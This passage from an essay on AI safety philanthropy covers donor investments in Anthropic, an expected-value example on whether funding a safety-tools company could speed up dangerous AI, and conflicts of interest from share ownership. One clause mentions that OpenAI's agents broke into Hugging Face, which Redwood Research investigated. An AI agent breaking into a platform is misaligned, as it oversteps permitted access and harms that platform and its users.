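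Their early support gives them little influence now. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in the listing and another $26 billion privately. The total is more than 800 times the round Tallinn led, and the new shareholders may want faster growth.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but donors were right to help start it only if those rivals didn't speed up much in response. Nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without Anthropic.

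### A small chance of a large harm

Most AI safety companies will never train a frontier model, but a donor still has to consider whether their tools could help others build one sooner. Suppose a donor is considering a $10 million investment in a company whose tool finds faults in AI models. The donor expects the investment to improve safety as much as $5 million in good grants would. There is also a 5% chance that developers will use the tool to build stronger models sooner, which would bring dangerous AI forward by a month.

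To put a rough price on that month, the donor can look at what safety work costs. The funders listed in the opening section expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, or $150 million a month. If losing a month of preparation costs that much, the expected net benefit is

$5 million − (5% × $150 million) = −$2.5 million

so the investment does more harm than good, even though it is 95% likely to cause no acceleration. The chance of acceleration would have to be below 3.3% for the investment to be worthwhile. The table changes one assumption at a time.

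| Assumption changed | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0m | $7.5m | −$2.5m |
| Chance of acceleration is 1% | $5.0m | $1.5m | +$3.5m |
| AI arrives a week earlier instead of a month | $5.0m | $1.7m | +$3.3m |
| A lost month costs ten times as much | $5.0m | $75.0m | −$70.0m |
| Safety benefit is four times as large | $20.0m | $7.5m | +$12.5m |
| Only a 10% chance that the company needed the donor's money | $0.5m | $0.75m | −$0.25m |

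Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of acceleration from a 5% chance, and that difference alone reverses the answer. The dollar value of a month is even less certain. The last month before dangerous AI could be worth far more than $150 million, because researchers would then have the most relevant models to study. But 5% is probably too high an estimate for most small companies. Developers already spend so much that another $10 million makes no difference by itself, so the company would need an unusually good idea to speed up the whole field.

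The last row is relevant to Tallinn's defence. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the investment does less harm and less good, but the sign of the net effect stays the same. The investor can still make a difference personally, through influence, an endorsement or profits to give away. If the donor expects to earn $3 million more from the shares than from ordinary investments of the same risk, and gives the extra to equally good safety grants, the total rises from −$0.25 million to +$2.75 million. This is the strongest argument for buying into a developer that many others want to fund, as long as the donor's endorsement does little harm.

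### Conflicts of interest

Owning part of an AI developer gives a donor a reason to think well of it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour and partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn also took the concern about signalling approval seriously, but didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused to invest.

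Personal relationships can have the same effect. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic. Disclosing these ties let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgement but didn't make that judgement independent.

Moskovitz and Tuna went further in early 2025, when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. The nonprofit still has a financial incentive to see Anthropic succeed, because it will have more to give away if the shares rise. Anthropic's own charitable fund has a similar incentive. It began with 5% of the company, and the board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline.

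The conflict can also affect organisations that own no shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and Stan reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Publishing a finding that makes investors nervous could therefore make the researchers' future donors poorer. On Canelakes's figures, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of the shares set aside for charity by about $14 billion.

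A donor who already owns shares in a developer can reduce the conflict of interest by selling some of them as soon as the rules allow and moving the money into a broad index fund. Until then, people with no stake in the developer could choose which of its critics and examiners to fund, and pay them several years in advance. The donor could also write down now what would make it sell its shares or publicly criticise the company, such as the company releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests. The three foundations promised to leave if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values, but such a general promise is easy to reinterpret when the shares are very valuable.
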